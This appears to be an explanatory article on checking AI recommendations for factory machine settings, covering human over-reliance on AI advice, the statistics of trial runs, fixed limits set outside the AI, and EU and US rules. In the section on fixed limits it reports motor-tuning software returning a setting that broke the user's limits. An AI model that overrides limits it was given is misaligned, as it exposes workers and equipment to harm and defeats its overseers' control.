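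This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mistake is easy to make with machine settings too. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft European guidance on AI in drug manufacturing from an international network of inspectors, would make it harder. A process expert would have to approve a description of all the common and rare inputs the model should handle, and the firm would have to monitor whether real inputs still fit that description. Any factory could keep a similar list of the materials, machines and products that a tool's data cover. Operators can help, since they are often the first to know that the plastic comes from a new supplier.

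If the tool also displays a range around its prediction, an operator can test the ranges without any machine learning by recording in a logbook how many results fall outside them. If the ranges are meant to contain 95% of results, about 2 in 40 should fall outside. If six or more do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because that would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time if they were accurate.

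### Do people act on accuracy and confidence figures?

Showing a low confidence score helps only if people respond to it, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults online to identify look-alike animals and to decide which of two photos showed the bigger crowd. For most questions, participants saw a real recommendation from an image model of the time, and half of these recommendations were wrong. Some questions also came with short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar pictures and its scores for the picture shown.

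| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without advice, where the model was wrong | 58% | 71% |
| Right answers when shown the wrong advice | 22% | 35% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 9% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, no warning signs | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, with warning signs | 28% | 41% |

In the animal task, the warning sign was that the model gave both candidates low and nearly equal scores. In the crowd task, it was a dark, blurry or damaged photo. People rejected more of the wrong recommendations that came with a warning sign than of the other wrong ones, but they still followed 72% of the animal recommendations that came with one.

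That average includes people who never watched the video with the scores, but watching it did not reliably help. After watching, people who knew more maths tended to reject more of the doubtful recommendations and people who knew less tended to accept more, although most of these differences could be due to chance. A percentage on a factory screen might likewise make the tool look more scientific to someone who does not know how to use the number.

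People who had watched the video stating a model's accuracy did not follow the more accurate models more often, although accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the type of picture. They never found out whether their answers were right. An earlier experiment that Suresh and colleagues cite found that a higher stated accuracy raised trust somewhat, but that seeing how the model actually performed could override this effect. A plant would therefore probably do better to post how well the tool has performed on the plant's own machines than to post the vendor's accuracy figure.

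The participants were not operators and received no bonus for correct answers. Image models have improved greatly since 2020, which makes wrong recommendations rarer but gives no reason to expect people to spot them more easily.

Later results are mixed. In the 2026 experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, very trusting users accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave reasons to doubt its answer. But among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, attempts to improve reliance did harm almost as often as good. It may be safer for the software to withhold a recommendation when its confidence is low, because the operator then has no bad recommendation to follow. Under the draft Annex 22, firms should consider having a model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

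Practice in finding a model's mistakes might work better than a percentage, because it could teach people which cases to distrust. Suresh and colleagues did not test this. Before each set of questions, their participants saw three solved examples, which showed the right answers but not where the model tended to fail. The study's nearest evidence is that the 19 people with the highest scores in both maths and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most other groups, though they still followed some of it.

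Practice could also put people off a useful tool. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model make errors put people off using it. A training exercise should therefore mix good and bad recommendations, and show which materials or jobs the bad ones came from. The plant can count how many good and bad recommendations operators accept before and after the exercise.

Plants should not choose checkers by asking who understands AI. Suresh and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own knowledge with their test scores, and more of the self-described experts came from the lowest-scoring group than from either of the others. (It was also the largest group.)

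### Simulation and fixed limits

Before a robot arm moves, a simulation can show that it would hit a fixture, but it will not show that the gripper slips on oily parts unless someone has modelled the oil. A simulation that only displays the predictions of the tool's own surrogate model provides no independent evidence.

An operator can test a simulator by running settings whose results are already known, even though they cannot inspect its equations. If a setting that jammed the feeder last month runs without a jam in the simulation, the simulator cannot detect that kind of fault.

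CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends testing in stages. CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. Tests should start on equipment set aside for testing, where a crude model allows many quick attempts, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only afterwards to production. A virtual controller is enough when physical effects do not matter. For a robot program, this could mean a replay on screen, then an idle cell without parts, then the line.

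Limits set outside the AI, unlike the other checks, do not require anyone to detect an error. If the press controller refuses any pressure above 120 bar, it will block a recommendation of 150 whether the cause was thin data, a mistyped request or a worn sensor. The limit has to be somewhere the AI cannot change or ignore it, because an AI can break limits that it is left to apply itself. The motor-tuning software that Petrovic and colleagues tested, for example, could return a setting that broke the user's limits when no candidate met them.

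A limit on each setting can miss a dangerous combination, such as a moderate robot speed with an unusually heavy gripper. Where possible, the limit should apply to the quantity that causes harm, such as the measured force or temperature. Safety limits also don't prevent settings that are safe but produce scrap.

CISA recommends deciding in advance when to stop using the AI, for example when its performance falls below a threshold, and being able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control depends on people still knowing how to run the process by hand, and the same guidance lists losing that skill as a risk of overreliance.

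### What a trial run proves

A trial run can catch errors from any source, including ones nobody thought of, if the errors show up quickly. The more parts the trial produces without a problem, the stronger the evidence that the recommendation is sound.

Suppose a setting makes a fraction *p* of parts defective, and each part is independent of the others. The chance that one part is good is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* parts in a trial are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a defect rate of 10%, 30 good parts in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. After a clean trial of 30, a rate that high is hard to believe, but 5% is still quite possible. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have exactly a 5% chance:

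(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Good parts in a row | Exact upper bound on the defect rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A trial of 30 good parts with no defects is compatible with a defect rate of nearly 10%, even though it feels convincing to someone standing at the machine. If the trial produces one defect, the upper bound on the defect rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of parts tested, so one bad part in 300 allows a rate of up to 1.6%.

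These figures hold only if production conditions match the trial and the parts are independent. Suppose the new setting ruins every part made from certain lots of plastic. A trial of 300 parts from three lots then provides only three independent tests, and even if every part is good, as many as 63% of lots could still be bad. The plant would learn much more by spreading the same 300 parts over ten lots. A clean trial also doesn't guard against later drift, and a short one won't reveal a weld that cracks after six months.

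Repeating a trial until it passes also breaks the rule. At a true defect rate of 10%, a single trial of 30 parts has a 4% chance of showing no defects, but the chance that at least one of five such trials shows none is about 20%. Somebody should set the number of parts and the pass mark beforehand. Operators can otherwise run a trial and judge the parts themselves, and they are probably better at it than anyone else at the plant. The fixed limits have to be in place first, since a trial exposes the machine and the people around it to the new setting.

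The same arithmetic applies when an inspection model is tried on a set of test parts, but the relevant count is the number of parts with each kind of defect. If a test set of 300 housings includes only ten with fractures and the model finds all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of fractures in production. The draft Annex 22 would require every subgroup in the test data to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, though it gives no number. It would also generally bar firms from using the same physical objects for training and for the final test, which would prevent leakage from having photos of one housing in both sets.

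### When is a check worth its cost?

A check pays for itself if

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, and using a wrong one costs €5,000 more than catching it. If a wrong recommendation makes 5% of parts defective, a trial of 30 parts will produce at least one defect about 79% of the time, or roughly an 80% chance of catching the error. The trial is then worth up to 0.02 × 0.8 × €5,000 = €80, which covers 80 minutes if the machine and operator together cost €60 an hour.

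Checks also reject some good settings. If this one rejects 5% of them and each rejection wastes €100, these rejections cost about €5 per recommendation, which reduces the value of the check to €75. A second, equally good check is worth only €16, because the first has already caught four fifths of the errors, and it is worth nothing if it misses the same errors as the first.

The chance of error is the hardest figure to obtain. A new tool that has been right 50 times in a row could still be wrong up to 5.8% of the time, in which case the check would be worth about €230. After 300 right recommendations in a row, it could still be wrong up to 1% of the time, and the check is worth at most €40. This is a good reason to check every recommendation at first and fewer later, but only for the kinds of job in the record, so the count starts again with a new material.

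A plant should not use the rule to decide whether to guard against hazards that could kill or maim. Suppose a check costs €20, the plant counts a serious injury as a loss of €10 million, and it believes that one recommendation in a million would cause one. If the check has an 80% chance of catching the error, it is worth €8, and a plant following the rule would skip it. If the real chance of injury is one in 10,000, the check is worth €800. The plant cannot tell from experience which figure is right, because supporting the lower one would take about three million recommendations without an injury. The check would also miss a fifth of the dangerous settings, and when the plant skips it to save €20, someone else bears the risk of injury.

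A fixed limit applies regardless of how anyone estimates the risk or how alert the operator is. It can still fail, as the cut-off switch at Buncefield did, so it needs its own regular tests.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) follows this reasoning by requiring manufacturers to establish the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor the operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazards either, so a manufacturer could not defend a dangerous design by saying the operator should have rejected the recommendation.

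### Who has to check

The rules differ a great deal in their force and scope.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Published December 3, 2025, voluntary | Critical infrastructure | Owners, with their operators and engineers |
| US drug-manufacturing rules | In force | Drugs for the US market | The firm's quality unit |
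| EU draft Annex 22 | Draft, still under revision in November | AI with a direct effect on patients, product quality or data integrity | A process expert and, in some cases, a monitored operator |
| EU AI Act | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly AI that affects safety or fundamental rights | The provider, and people the user firm assigns |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | New machinery and safety components | The manufacturer, sometimes with an outside assessor |

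The joint guidance is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, such as water and power plants, but most of its advice would suit any factory. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and recommends putting an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It urges more caution with AI that adjusts controls directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices. It also says firms should expect vendors to tell them about any sign that a product gives improper advice, which would reveal some of the many failures now kept secret.

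US drug makers must follow federal manufacturing rules that long predate AI and do not mention it. The rules require a firm's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's quality. They also require one person to sign each master production record and a second to check and sign it independently. In a 2026 letter to Purolea, the FDA applied the duty to review to AI-drafted documents.

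Europe does not yet have an equivalent rule specifically for AI. The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft Annex 22 from July to October 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft drew about 1,300 comments, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final version by the end of 2026, and the text was still a draft on November 4. The draft excludes models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for the same input, and says firms should not use either in critical work. That rules out language models and probably also a Bayesian optimiser that updates itself after every production run, but not a fixed setting that the optimiser had found earlier and the firm had then validated.

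The ban on language models may not last. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, the consultation suggested support for allowing them. The agency asked experts what safeguards could make this acceptable, and whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

The AI Act covers far more industries but will affect few configuration tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that recommends a print speed is therefore unlikely to count as a safety component, but software that sets how hard a robot pushes beside a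 worker might.

High-risk duties apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products as a safety component, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. For tools outside the high-risk group, firms' main duty already in force is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Under the July amendment, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

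The July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* states that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need a separate assessment under the Act. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from January 20, 2027, according to a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document. A European Parliament summary states that under this regulation, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

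The Commission must instead write the Act's main technical requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment, argues that this moves the protection without removing it. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards or human judgement.

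The list of requirements to carry over partly supports the critics. It includes the Act's section on how manufacturers design a system for human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires a firm using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The manufacturer may therefore have to build a machine that someone can oversee, but the new machinery requirements need not oblige the factory to find a person able to do it. Employers' general duties to keep workers safe still apply.

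### Can someone approve what they cannot judge?

A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will reject both at the same rate. In the earlier example, 2% of recommendations are wrong, accepting a wrong one costs €5,000, and rejecting a right one wastes €100. A reviewer who rejects 10% at random saves €10 per recommendation on average and wastes €9.80, not counting the cost of the reviewer's time. In practice, such a reviewer is more likely to approve everything, which saves nothing, and the reviewer's signature will still suggest that the recommendations were checked.

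Competence in the subject is necessary but may not be enough. At Purolea, apparently nobody knew the rule that the AI had left out, so a colleague's second signature would not have caught the omission. The reviewers in Bhandari's example worked in quality but still approved the wrong grades because each one looked plausible. The error was visible only across many results. If about a fifth of deviations are normally high risk, a run of 30 with none would happen by chance about once in 800 times. A simple monthly count of high-risk grades at each site would reveal such a run.

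The draft Annex 22 would let firms test a model less thoroughly if a person reviews its output, but they would then have to monitor that person's training and consistency, as they would for any other manual process. Bhandari considers this monitoring the harder part, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently. The condition is sensible, since without it a firm could replace a test of the model with a reviewer whose error rate nobody knows.

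A plant can test a reviewer by inserting wrong recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard so that none reaches a machine, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The test needs many inserted errors. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer who catches all of 30 could still miss nearly one in ten. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer who catches a melt temperature of 500 °C may miss one that is 7 °C too high.

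People also become less attentive when they check for long periods. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a machine that is safe only if an operator closely checks every recommendation would be hard to reconcile with the regulation.

It makes sense for each person to approve only the parts of a recommendation they can judge. The operator can confirm that the material and machine match the job and that the trial parts are good. A process expert can approve the limits, the pass mark and the requirements a procedure must include. Whoever built or supplied the model must answer for its test data, and a small firm may need to hire someone to examine that data. If nobody can judge some part of a recommendation, and neither a trial nor a fixed limit covers it, the plant should keep using its established setting.
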